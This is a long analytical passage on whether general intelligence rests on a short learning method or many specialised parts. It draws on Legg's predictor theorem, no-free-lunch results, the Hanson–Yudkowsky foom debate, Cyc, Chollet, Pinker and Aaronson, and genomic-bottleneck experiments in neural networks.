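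The result is the simple pattern 10101…, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. Its designer might add a rule to expect alternation whenever the last four bits alternate. The same trick then produces 10100110…, and the improved predictor gets every bit of that wrong too. Predictors that give probabilities are no more accurate than random guesses if one always writes the bit they give the lower probability.

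The defeating sequence is about as simple as the predictor, because a program can generate it with a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to write the opposite of each guess. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no program can compute its predictions, so none can write their opposites.

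Legg's main theorem follows in two steps. Suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence with a description length of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats it must then have a description length of more than n. But that sequence is at most slightly more complex than p, so

K(p) ≥ n − a small constant.

A predictor that learns every sequence of up to 1,000 bits must therefore be about 1,000 bits long, and one that learns every sequence of up to a billion bits must be about a billion bits long.

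Predictors of roughly that size exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, a predictor that contains h can run all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed enough bits, then follow one that matches the sequence so far. Eventually only the h endless programs print enough bits, and the predictor settles on a correct one. Writing down h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 1,021 if n is 1,000, and the remaining instructions have a fixed length.

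Nearly all of the extra length in this construction stores a single number, the count of short programs that never stop. That number contains no facts about physics, faces or English grammar.

Legg adds a result in the style of Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. For any such axioms there is a limit, probably around n = 1,000, above which nobody can prove from them that any particular predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits. If somebody could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor the proof was about. That program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor, which the main theorem rules out if n is large. The construction with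 h doesn't avoid this limit, because for large n nobody can prove what h is.

Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But this limits what researchers can prove, and engineers rarely prove, before building a system, that it will learn everything of a certain kind.

### Do real minds need to learn everything?

Legg's theorem implies that powerful predictors are necessarily complex, but this gives Hanson little support because the theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. People have never met that standard. If a program could in principle compute a person's guesses, then some sequence would make every one of those guesses wrong. Nobody has encountered such a sequence, and people have learned physics regardless. A mind needs to learn the patterns that its world contains, and the theorem does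 not establish how complex a mind must be to do that.

The sequences behind the theorem also take so long to compute that no practical machine could produce them. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit a program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far. Only sequences that take longer to compute can defeat it. If nothing in nature takes that long to compute, then a short program that a computer could run, at least in principle, would learn every deterministic pattern in nature.

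This predictor is far too slow to be useful. After only 100 bits, it could need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make one guess. If the predictor has to be about as fast as whatever it predicts, the theorem applies again, because writing the opposite of a guess takes hardly any extra time. Every fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple and as quick to generate. A fast predictor for all fast sequences up to n bits still needs about n bits. But this too requires the predictor to succeed on every sequence, including those constructed to make it fail.

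A 300-kilobyte program is 2.4 million bits long, which is tiny by the standards of modern software. The theorem allows a predictor of that size to learn every sequence with a description length of up to about 2.4 million bits. Legg is right that such a program would not be elegant, if "elegant" means that it fits on a page. But in the argument about AI, a 300-kilobyte method that could learn almost anything would count as extremely simple.

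The theorem still gives Hanson's side some support. No system that runs on a computer is universal, so "general intelligence" has to mean success on a limited range of problems. A designer can widen that range by adding to the system, but it will never cover every problem. The theorem leaves open whether the range that matters in practice requires a thousand bits of built-in method or a billion.

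### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general methods more directly. They show that every learning algorithm does equally well on average across all possible problems of a certain type, if each problem is counted as equally likely. People often conclude that an algorithm must contain knowledge of the particular field it is designed for.

Three photographs each show either a cat or a dog, so there are eight ways to label them. An algorithm that has seen two of the labels has to guess the third. Whatever those two labels are, two of the eight labelings remain, one with a cat in the third photograph and one with a dog. If all eight were equally likely, any guess would be right half the time. The same would be true of a million photographs, even if the algorithm had seen all but one of the labels.

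In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) object to the assumption that all problems are equally likely. On that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence that the sky will be blue tomorrow. Almost every possible labelling of a million photographs is as patternless as a series of coin tosses, for the same reason that almost every long string has no short description. An average over all problems therefore consists almost entirely of problems that nobody could learn and that few people would care about.

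They propose to give simpler problems more weight, as Solomonoff's method does, in line with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. They prove that, with these weights, some algorithm does better than chance when it has seen all but a fixed number of the labels. They admit that this result is "extremely weak". The proof only needs an algorithm that guesses 1 whenever every label it has seen is 1, and the improvement over chance may be tiny.

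Lattimore and Hutter get a much stronger result for an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with the labels it has seen. Suppose n items have a simple description, the true rule takes K bits to describe, and a randomly chosen fraction θ of the items have labels. If θ is small, the algorithm mislabels at most a fraction of about 2K/(nθ) of the other items. With a million items, a 1,000-bit rule and labels for a tenth of the items, this is about 2 per cent, ignoring some constants.

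Choosing the examples at random is important because even an ideal preference for simplicity can fail if the examples are badly chosen. In one of their cases, the items are the sixteen four-bit strings, in order, and each string's label is its first bit. An algorithm given only the first eight labels gets only zeros. The simplest rule that fits is that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight strings. Choosing the examples by tossing a coin would probably avoid this.

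The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs some assumption about which problems it will face, but they don't show that the assumption has to be long or specific to one field. For example, "prefer simple rules" fits on one line. However, no program can carry out Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm either. They suggest using ordinary compression programs as a substitute, but each of those recognises only certain kinds of pattern. So the reply establishes that a general assumption could work in principle, but leaves open how much a practical learner would have to add to it.

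### How much does simplicity explain?

Some philosophers doubt that Solomonoff's method shows even that much. Tom Sterkenburg, of LMU Munich, reviews the debate in a draft chapter released in March 2026. He accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't amount to a universal method of prediction. Such a method would have to detect every computable pattern and be computable itself, and Putnam's argument shows that no method can meet both conditions. Defenders sometimes reply that a program can at least approximate Solomonoff's weights from below. Sterkenburg answers that this doesn't hold for the predictions, because they are ratios of those weights, and an estimate of a ratio may get worse before it gets better.

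He also questions how much of the method's success is due to its preference for simple patterns. The method eventually learns any computable pattern because it gives every one of them some weight. Any other weighting would also succeed eventually, as long as no pattern got zero. On this view, the mathematics supports ruling nothing out much more than it supports Occam's razor.

That is right in the long run, but simplicity affects how fast a learner gets there. Under one standard way of scoring predictions, Sterkenburg shows that the extra loss from not knowing the right hypothesis at the start is at most −log₂ w, where w is the hypothesis's initial weight. This limit is 20 bits for a weight of 2^−20 and a million bits for a weight of 2^−1,000,000. The weights add up to at most 1, so only a few hypotheses can have large ones. A learner therefore does well quickly only if it happens to give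 large weights to the patterns in its surroundings. Solomonoff's method gives larger weights to patterns with short descriptions in the chosen programming language, but the mathematics does not determine which language suits our world.

This matters for claims that intelligence is simple, because a designer can shorten any program by building what it needs into the language. Even between ordinary languages, a difference of a few thousand bits can increase the number of mistakes a learner makes before it learns the pattern from a handful to several thousand.

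Researchers often treat Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard" that practical systems should approximate. Sterkenburg argues that this advice gives almost no guidance, because any predictor that a computer can run counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language and time limits. Any approximation that a computer can run also loses the guarantee that made Solomonoff induction attractive, which is that it learns every computable pattern.

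Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to recent work on neural networks. One group of researchers set a network's parameters at random many times and recorded which functions it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and the group saw a similarity to Solomonoff induction. The frequencies were roughly what Solomonoff's weights would suggest, with description length estimated by a common compression method. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be important but is only a starting point, because it shows a preference for the patterns that one type of compression detects. Researchers would still have to work out which kinds of data that preference suits and where it fails.

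A preference for simple functions can have a short description. The code that sets up a neural network is short, and if the preference comes from that code, a practical learner can get a useful assumption about the world in very few bits. That would favour Yudkowsky's side, since a short program would then contain much of what a fast learner needs. If the preference turned out to work only for some kinds of problem, and each of the others needed its own, that would favour Hanson's side.

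## Why might intelligence need many specific parts?

Robin Hanson expects any capable mind to contain a very large number of tools, each of which works only on some kinds of problem. He argues for this in *Irreducible Detail*, a short essay that starts with the limits of scientific theories and finishes with foom. The argument has four steps:

1. Many fields are full of detail that no cheap general theory can predict.
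2. Minds and software are capable mainly because they contain many tools that are not fully general.
3. Most gains in intelligence therefore come from accumulating many parts, each of which costs a lot to make or find.
4. So there may well be no single discovery that would give one project an overwhelming lead over everyone else.

Hanson supports the first step with examples from five fields. Thermodynamics can predict the pressure of a gas but not the path of each molecule, and according to the theory, those paths are very hard to find out. In finance, anyone who could easily predict the price of a particular share would make a fortune, so few people can have that ability. Good codes look random, and codebreakers succeed by knowing many specific things about codes and their weaknesses. Anyone who could easily foresee the details of an innovation would profit from it and introduce it sooner.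 Most ecologists doubt that a simple theory could predict the details of a particular ecosystem, because each species has adapted to the details of the others.

Most of these examples give little support to the second step, because they show limits on what any mind can predict, however it is built. A mind with 100,000 tools would have as much trouble tracking every molecule in a room as a mind with ten. One reader of the essay also distinguished fixed limits from those that arise because a system adapts whenever someone finds a better theory of it. Share prices adapt in this way, and are hard to predict because traders of similar ability have already acted on what they know. A trader far more capable than the rest might do very well for a time. So the finance example depends on the assumption that nobody is far ahead, which is what Hanson wants to prove.

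Codes and ecosystems are better examples, because skill with them consists of knowing details. To learn what a certain beetle eats, a biologist has to study the beetle and its neighbours. But this only shows that a capable mind will hold a lot of content, which Yudkowsky accepts. The same method of investigation could fill one notebook on beetles and another on orchids.

The second step therefore depends on what minds and software are like. Hanson believes that the brain contains many powerful modules and uses many of them for each task. These modules would fail in some possible universes but often work in ours. He argues that ordinary software also becomes more capable by gaining more and better modules, which usually matters more than the architecture that organises them. An office program, for instance, has separate code for spelling, fonts, printing and file formats, and nobody knows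 a compact principle that would generate it all.

He adds that competing software firms have already made most of the improvements that pay for themselves. That is plausible for improvements that firms know how to look for, but it is weak evidence about a discovery that nobody has thought to look for.

### Evidence from innovation

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the 2011 debate, Hanson draws on economic research which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer, and they usually need many smaller ones before they are useful. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it at once would be an extreme exception.

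Hanson developed this point in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total improvement. He said that what people learn at school and at work, and what firms know, follows a similar pattern, in which a few general tools are very valuable but most of the total value is in specific ones. If intelligence has ten pieces, each must be large and finding one would be a major event, but if it has 100,000, a typical discovery would hardly matter.

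Hanson suspects that other people expect ten because they picture intelligence as something academics have. They look at John von Neumann, the mathematician who also helped found game theory and computer science, and assume that he must have been better in about five fundamental ways. Someone who studied firms or living organisms would expect his advantage to consist of many small things. Hanson also thinks insects' intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, and he thought engineers in 2019 could not have matched them even if they had tried.

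Hanson's figures on academic research are less persuasive. Papers with few citations account for most citations in every field, even mathematics, and he takes this as a sign that progress comes in small pieces everywhere. But the same pattern in fields as different as mathematics and sociology may reflect how academics cite one another more than how their fields progress.

Two of Hanson's reasons from 2011 came from AI research. Veterans of the field told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also thought that most successes came when cheaper hardware let researchers run old methods with more computing power, or when a team combined many small contributions, as IBM did with Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. Success from combining contributions supports his view, but success from cheaper hardware doesn't favor either side,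 since a short general method that had lacked computing power would also improve once computing became cheap.

Hanson's account of human evolution seems to conflict with his fourth step, because it implies that a few modest changes gave one species an overwhelming lead. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate innovations through culture. This required only modest improvements in watching others, copying them, controlling fine movements and making distinct sounds, which together crossed a threshold and led humans to dominate every other species. Hanson's answer in *Debating Yudkowsky* is that chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor work alongside them well enough to share the gains. Latecomers to farming and industry could do so, and still gained a great deal. His fourth step therefore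 depends on whether rival AI teams could copy each other, as well as on how many parts intelligence has.

### Knowledge by hand

Hanson's view has older roots in AI. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, helped develop expert systems, which are programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules collected from specialists such as doctors. In the 1980s he and Douglas Lenat proposed what they called the knowledge principle, which holds that a program does a task well mainly because of its specific knowledge about that task, and that its general method of reasoning matters much less.

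Lenat had reached this conclusion through EURISKO, a program he wrote that could revise its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky considered it the most promising self-improving program anyone had built. Lenat thought it had stalled because it had too little knowledge, and that the more knowledge a system has, the faster it can learn. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, including facts too obvious for encyclopedias to include. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest on its own by reading and asking questions.

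In 2008 Hanson called Cyc's collection spectacular and expected serious AI projects to import it. Three years later he conceded that Cyc did not learn fast despite having a lot of content. He suggested that it might need more, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023, but it never began directing its own learning as he had planned. Today's language models learned to answer everyday questions from ordinary text.

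Cyc's history is strong evidence against the method of entering knowledge by hand as logical statements. It is weaker evidence against the knowledge principle, because successful language models also contain an enormous amount of information. Lenat may have been right that a machine needs to know a lot, but wrong about how it would get that knowledge.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, applied a similar idea to the mind as a whole. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he describes a child building a tower of blocks. A process called Builder starts the tower, adds blocks and determines when to stop. To add a block, it uses other processes that find one, pick it up and put it down, and these use simpler processes for seeing and grasping. None of the processes is intelligent by itself. Minsky thought intelligence comes from the great variety of such processes, and that no single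 principle explains it.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby gave an evolutionary reason to expect intelligence to need many specific parts. Natural selection keeps whatever solved the problems an animal's ancestors faced, and does not particularly favor simple or general designs. Different problems may also need different solutions, since a good rule for choosing food is a poor one for choosing a mate.

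Their best-known evidence is a puzzle with four cards, which show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right answer is A and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people choose both. If the cards instead represent four drinkers and the rule is "anyone who drinks beer must be over 18", most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logic is identical, so a purely general reasoner should do equally well on both. Cosmides inferred that people have a specialised ability to detect cheating. Other psychologists think the second version makes it clearer which cards could break the rule, so the result shows that people reason unevenly but does not prove that they evolved a module for detecting cheats.

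### Yudkowsky's earlier view

Six years before he debated Hanson, Yudkowsky held the opposite view on much of this question. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He quoted Cosmides and Tooby with approval and accused AI researchers of "physics envy". Physicists had explained many complicated phenomena with a few equations, and AI researchers hoped to explain the mind just as simply. Successive groups announced that the key was logic, parallel processing, or learning from examples, then dropped the idea when it didn't produce intelligence. Yudkowsky believed that this search for a single essence was central to AI's past failures.

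He proposed that a mind consists of many subsystems working on several levels, from sensory processing through concepts and thoughts to deliberation. Unlike Hanson's tools, many of these subsystems would serve other parts of the mind and have no outside task of their own. He compared them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body but doesn't itself chase prey. A person without a heart would die, rather than just run more slowly.

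If intelligence is like this, Hanson's fourth step does not follow from the first three. When 100,000 parts contribute equally and independently, a team that secretly finds ten of them is only 0.01 per cent ahead. But when parts depend on one another, a system with nearly all of them may do almost nothing until someone adds the last one. In 2002, Yudkowsky already expected an AI to improve itself, because even a primitive mind could help build further complexity. He saw no conflict between this and his belief that intelligence has many parts.

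The essay also uses a parable to criticize projects like Cyc. Researchers who don't know how addition works try to build an "expert system" by recording every sum separately, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. For 32-bit numbers there are 2³² × 2³² pairs, so the table would need about 18 billion billion entries. The researchers might conclude that arithmetic can't be reduced to anything simpler, even though a short procedure for adding digits and carrying would replace the whole table. The parable shows why a long list of facts is poor evidence that no short rule produces them. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair, since it doesn't prove that common sense has a similar procedure behind it.

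By 2008 Yudkowsky had changed his mind and attributed most of a mind's architecture to deep insights, and by 2011 he guessed that about ten were still missing. Much of the change came from his view of probability theory, which he later recalled having first regarded as a tool rather than a law. He came to believe that every process that reasons well, however improvised it looks, works because it approximates the Bayesian rules for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The critic Richard Loosemore, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, quotes an intermediate version of this view from a mailing list, in which Yudkowsky grants that real intelligence has "subtleties" missing from standard Bayesian decision theory but insists that the theory can describe far more than beginners suppose.

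A machine governed by a simple law can still be complicated. The formula for the maximum efficiency of any heat engine fits on one line, but a working engine may have hundreds of parts. Yudkowsky could therefore accept a simple law of intelligence and keep most of what he had believed about brains, and to some extent he did. In 2017 he still expected the part of the brain that handles vision to have a lot of inherited complexity specific to seeing. Even ten missing insights would be several principles rather than one. But he did change his estimate of how much a few insights could contribute to the remaining work. In 2002 he had advised researchers to assume that the problem was always harder and deeper than it looked.

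### Is intelligence always fitted to a situation?

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, the human brain is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's brain is specialised in being an octopus. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes that move with the head. He also argued that a brain needs a culture to develop human intelligence, since children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. Most of that intelligence, he wrote, is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions.

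Chollet also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't rule out general methods in a world where simple patterns are common. Yudkowsky used a coin to make this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Take a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. It is perfect for one coin and bad for most others. A more general rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives heads a probability of

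(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50 per cent, and if 73 of the first 100 flips land heads, it reaches 74/102, or about 72.5 per cent. It would also adapt to a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. But if the flips go heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles on one third for ever, while a person soon predicts every flip. People are more general than Laplace's rule, and Solomonoff induction would be more general than people.

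The coin example also applies to the octopus argument. A brain's expectations about its body could be fixed, like the rule that always gives 73 per cent, or they could be a starting point that experience changes, like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already on record. That version of Laplace's rule also starts at 73 per cent, but after 1,000 flips of the coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, its estimate would be 13 per cent, and after 10,000 it would be below 8. Chollet's conclusion requires expectations that experience cannot overcome. Yudkowsky does not claim to know which kind the brain's control of movement has, but he notes that people using their whole intelligence have learned to fly aircraft and walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived.

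He has a similar answer about children raised in the wild. Human children have nearly always grown up among adults, so there was no selection pressure to encode in the genes what every child could learn from them. Children's failure to develop alone therefore doesn't show how much information culture supplies, or whether a machine would have to get it the same way. Chollet is right that some experience is necessary, but it doesn't follow that the amount is large, or that a machine would take decades rather than days to collect it.

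These replies refute the claim that general intelligence is impossible, but they don't show that the necessary content is small. Yudkowsky's main evidence that the content is small was AlphaGo Zero, a program that had recently taught itself Go in three days, and Hanson disputed how much it proved.

### Pinker's gadgets

Five years later Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, defended a view close to Chollet's in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is clever, for example, depends on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays by professional or college rules. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and expects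 AI to produce "just better and better gadgets".

The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. Whether a strategy is clever depends on the goal and the rules, but a coach who understands basketball can use the same brain to plan for either set of rules.

Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of general intelligence and offered an example instead. Suppose a computer simulates Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of copies, along with simulations of some other great minds, would soon do most of the world's important thinking.

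Pinker answered that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas, including world politics. The number of possible theories also grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would barely help, and experiments would still take as long as before. Aaronson replied that a simulation of Einstein would already have his talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories, and the extra speed would add to that. He is right about that, although the wait for experiments would remain. But a copy of a brain would include all of its specialised parts. The example shows that machines could far outthink people, and it would show this even if intelligence had 100,000 parts.

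In their second exchange, Pinker compared "superintelligence" to the powers of Superman. Anyone can imagine one body with flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and engineers have built machines with each ability, but no single "superpower" physiology produces them all. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replied with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device would talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. A general-purpose computer does all of these, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks such different abilities can't share a mechanism. But each function also needed its own software, which programmers spent years writing, so Hanson could use the same example to illustrate his second step.

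Pinker also pointed out in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3, then a leading language model, to answer email or draft legal briefs except as a demonstration. People now use its successors for both, and for translation and programming. That counts against the idea that each task will need its own gadget, though one system may still contain many specialised parts.

### What would the parts be for?

Humans learned physics, chemistry and programming without evolving separate modules for them. Critics of the modular view consider this the main reason to think that the brain's important abilities are general.

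Defenders answer that the parts specialise in subtasks. A carpenter can build a wardrobe or a chest of drawers with the same saw, drill and screwdriver, used in a different order. A physicist might likewise combine spatial imagination, language, memory and a sense of number, each of which evolved for something else. On this account, the brain is general because its parts together cover enough subtasks.

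The answer saves Hanson's second step but weakens his third. A few dozen tools are enough to build thousands of kinds of furniture, so a toolbox need not be large. A new tool that is useful for nearly every job would therefore be a big discovery. Hanson responded in 2017 that programmers already have many such tools. Methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data are simple and general, and far outperform any person at those tasks, but they have not added up to anything like a human mind. Most useful software combines simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty.

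In the toolbox analogy, Hanson's view is that most of a carpenter's ability lies in knowing which tool to use, when, and on which wood. That knowledge is a large body of content. His opponents can agree and still expect one good learning method to acquire it, as an apprentice does. Hanson accepted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong, and thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest systems turn out to be. He told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would also influence him, and that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would influence him most.

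## Why do others expect a short general method?

People can do mathematics and build rockets, although they did not evolve to do either. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes takes this as a sign that the brain contains a single method that can learn almost anything. He writes that about eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that someone who wants to go into industrial design works out how. Someone operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within a few hours, without anyone first having to run a research project or breed people for the task.

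Byrnes thinks a single AI design will learn each job much as a new employee does, so bringing AI into a new line of business will no longer require development work. Many economists think people will have to do a lot of that work each time, while many AI researchers think future AI systems will do it.

Defenders of the modular view can reply that people combine old mental tools in new ways, as a carpenter combines physical ones. This explanation is harder to maintain when the brain takes in information through a channel that evolution never provided. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a device that delivers images as patterns of stimulation on the tongue, through which blind people can develop a crude form of sight. Other blind people have learned to find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes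 mainly in regions that handle vision in sighted people. However, a region that locates objects could be specialised and still accept information from either the eyes or the ears.

The list of human achievements is also biased, because it contains only what human brains have been able to do. Nobody can list the sciences that people are unable to invent. So the examples are good evidence of a method much broader than the tasks that shaped it, but weak evidence that the method is close to universal.

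### How much of a brain can genes describe?

The genome limits how long the inborn part of the brain's design can be. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter carries two bits, and the human genome's roughly three billion letters hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of this DNA seems to have no function. Geneticists estimate the functional share by comparing species, because natural selection removes harmful changes from functional DNA while changes elsewhere accumulate. Many of their estimates fall between 5 and 15 per cent, and a tenth of the genome would be 75 megabytes.

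Those 75 megabytes cover the whole body. Nobody can separate out the brain's share exactly, because neurons use many of the same genes as liver cells. If a third of the working DNA mattered specifically to the brain, which is only a guess, the brain's share would be 25 megabytes.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates the length of a full list of the brain's connections. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Each entry must identify one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits.

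| | Bits | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 750 |
| Working tenth of the genome | 6 × 10⁸ | 75 |
| A third of that, for the brain | 2 × 10⁸ | 25 |
| List of every connection in the brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 460 million |

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the entire genome. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per connection, and the list is still about 17,000 times too long.

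Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs 302 × 302, or about 90,000, yes-or-no entries. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the worm's genome at about 200 million bits, which is enough to store that table 2,000 times over. The worm's wiring is in fact largely the same across individuals.

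Human genes therefore cannot list most of the connections in an adult brain, and must instead contain rules for growing them. But people don't necessarily learn everything the genes leave out. Zador points out that a nervous system laid out as a grid would need only one rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", however large it grew. Chance also determines many details, which make the list longer without adding to intelligence. The gap between 25 megabytes and 460 million megabytes is therefore a poor measure of how much a brain learns.

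### What the size of the genome leaves open

Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in "our (rather small) genome". The genome does limit the length of whatever people are born with, but a short program can be very hard to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible strings of 25 megabytes. Evolution found a working one by testing what Zador calls "countless quadrillions" of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

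For most of that time, no animal could do mathematics. Vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago, the basic layout of the mammalian cortex was in place by about 100 million years ago, and modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. Zador infers that human intelligence may be a small step beyond a mouse's. But how long an ability took to evolve is evidently an unreliable guide to how hard engineers will find it. Language models can already solve hard problems in mathematics, while no robot can look after itself as well as a mouse does.

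Also, 25 megabytes is not especially short. It holds more than 600,000 lines of computer code at 40 characters a line. Hanson's 100,000 parts would fit if each took up no more than 250 bytes, about the length of a long sentence. That is a tight limit for a mental tool, though parts that share code could do more with it. So the genome is too small for a very large inborn encyclopedia, but it has room for a great many inborn parts.

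*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that evolution would have kept the inborn part well below that limit, because copying every extra bit takes energy and short solutions are easier to find. The essay admits that these pressures are hard to quantify. The pressure from copying can't be very severe, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. Zador suspects that a small genome may even be an advantage, because it forces evolution to settle on general rules.

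DNA also does nothing by itself. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads it, and chemistry then folds proteins and moves cells without further instructions. *The Genomic Code* (2024) treats the genome as a compressed model of the organism that development has to decode. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the structure of the finished animal partly to genetic instructions and partly to self-organisation during growth. The egg works like an interpreter for a programming language, and 25 megabytes may be enough only because so much is already built into the language. To run the same program on a computer, someone would have to write out whatever parts of that chemistry matter for thinking. This might not add much to the total, since genes encode most of the cell's machinery and the laws of chemistry are compact, but nobody knows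 how much.

Finally, people learn from experience, so the size of the genome limits only what a newborn starts with. They sometimes need surprisingly little of that experience. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without exposure to any grammatical language created one of their own. Byrnes contrasts them with a language model that has never seen grammatical text.

### Growing a network from a few rules

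Byrnes infers from the mismatch between genome and brain that evolution found a compact learning method. Zador, who calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck", draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks that most animal behaviour involves little learning, because evolution has compressed ready-made solutions into rules for wiring the brain. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and shape, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

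Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues tested how much ability such rules can encode. They used a small neural network to represent the genome and a large one to represent the brain. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the large network's parameters.

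The researchers briefly trained the large network on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting parameters. The small network's imperfect copy became the large network's new starting point. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times, then measured how well a newly generated large network did before any training of its own. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on either task.

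| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Networks compressed roughly 3,500-fold still played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start. The team compressed the network for a simulated cheetah only about fivefold, but the cheetah ran normally from its first attempt. Ordinary training often taught the cheetah to slide along on its back or tumble on its head, which earned similar rewards.

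On the photographs, the compressed networks began with a large advantage but learned no faster, improving along the same curve as a network that started from random parameters. Compression didn't reliably help with new tasks either. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started from scratch. Transfer from photographs to house numbers went better, matching ordinary transfer with 92 times fewer stored parameters. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple features, and transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

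These experiments are good evidence that a short rule can produce a large network that works immediately. They are much weaker evidence for a short general method, because each small network held the recipe for one skill. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the small network behind the 94 per cent score takes up about 8 kilobytes, and more than 3,000 recipes of that size would fit into 25 megabytes. A brain built this way could come with many separate skills, which would fit Hanson's view better than Byrnes's.

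Other teams have imitated development in different ways. *Complex computation from developmental priors* builds the connections between neurons from interactions between a few simulated genes. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), the n × n table of connection strengths becomes a product of three smaller tables, of sizes n × g, g × g and g × n, where n is the number of neurons and g is the number of genes. For 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, 20,100 numbers replace a million. In 2022, Stöckl, Lang and Maass let simulated evolution adjust only the probability that one type of cell connects to another. Some of the resulting networks could control movement without learning.

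*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. The figure is uncertain because the random group included only 65 competent networks and its connection strengths followed a different distribution.

### One circuit, many uses

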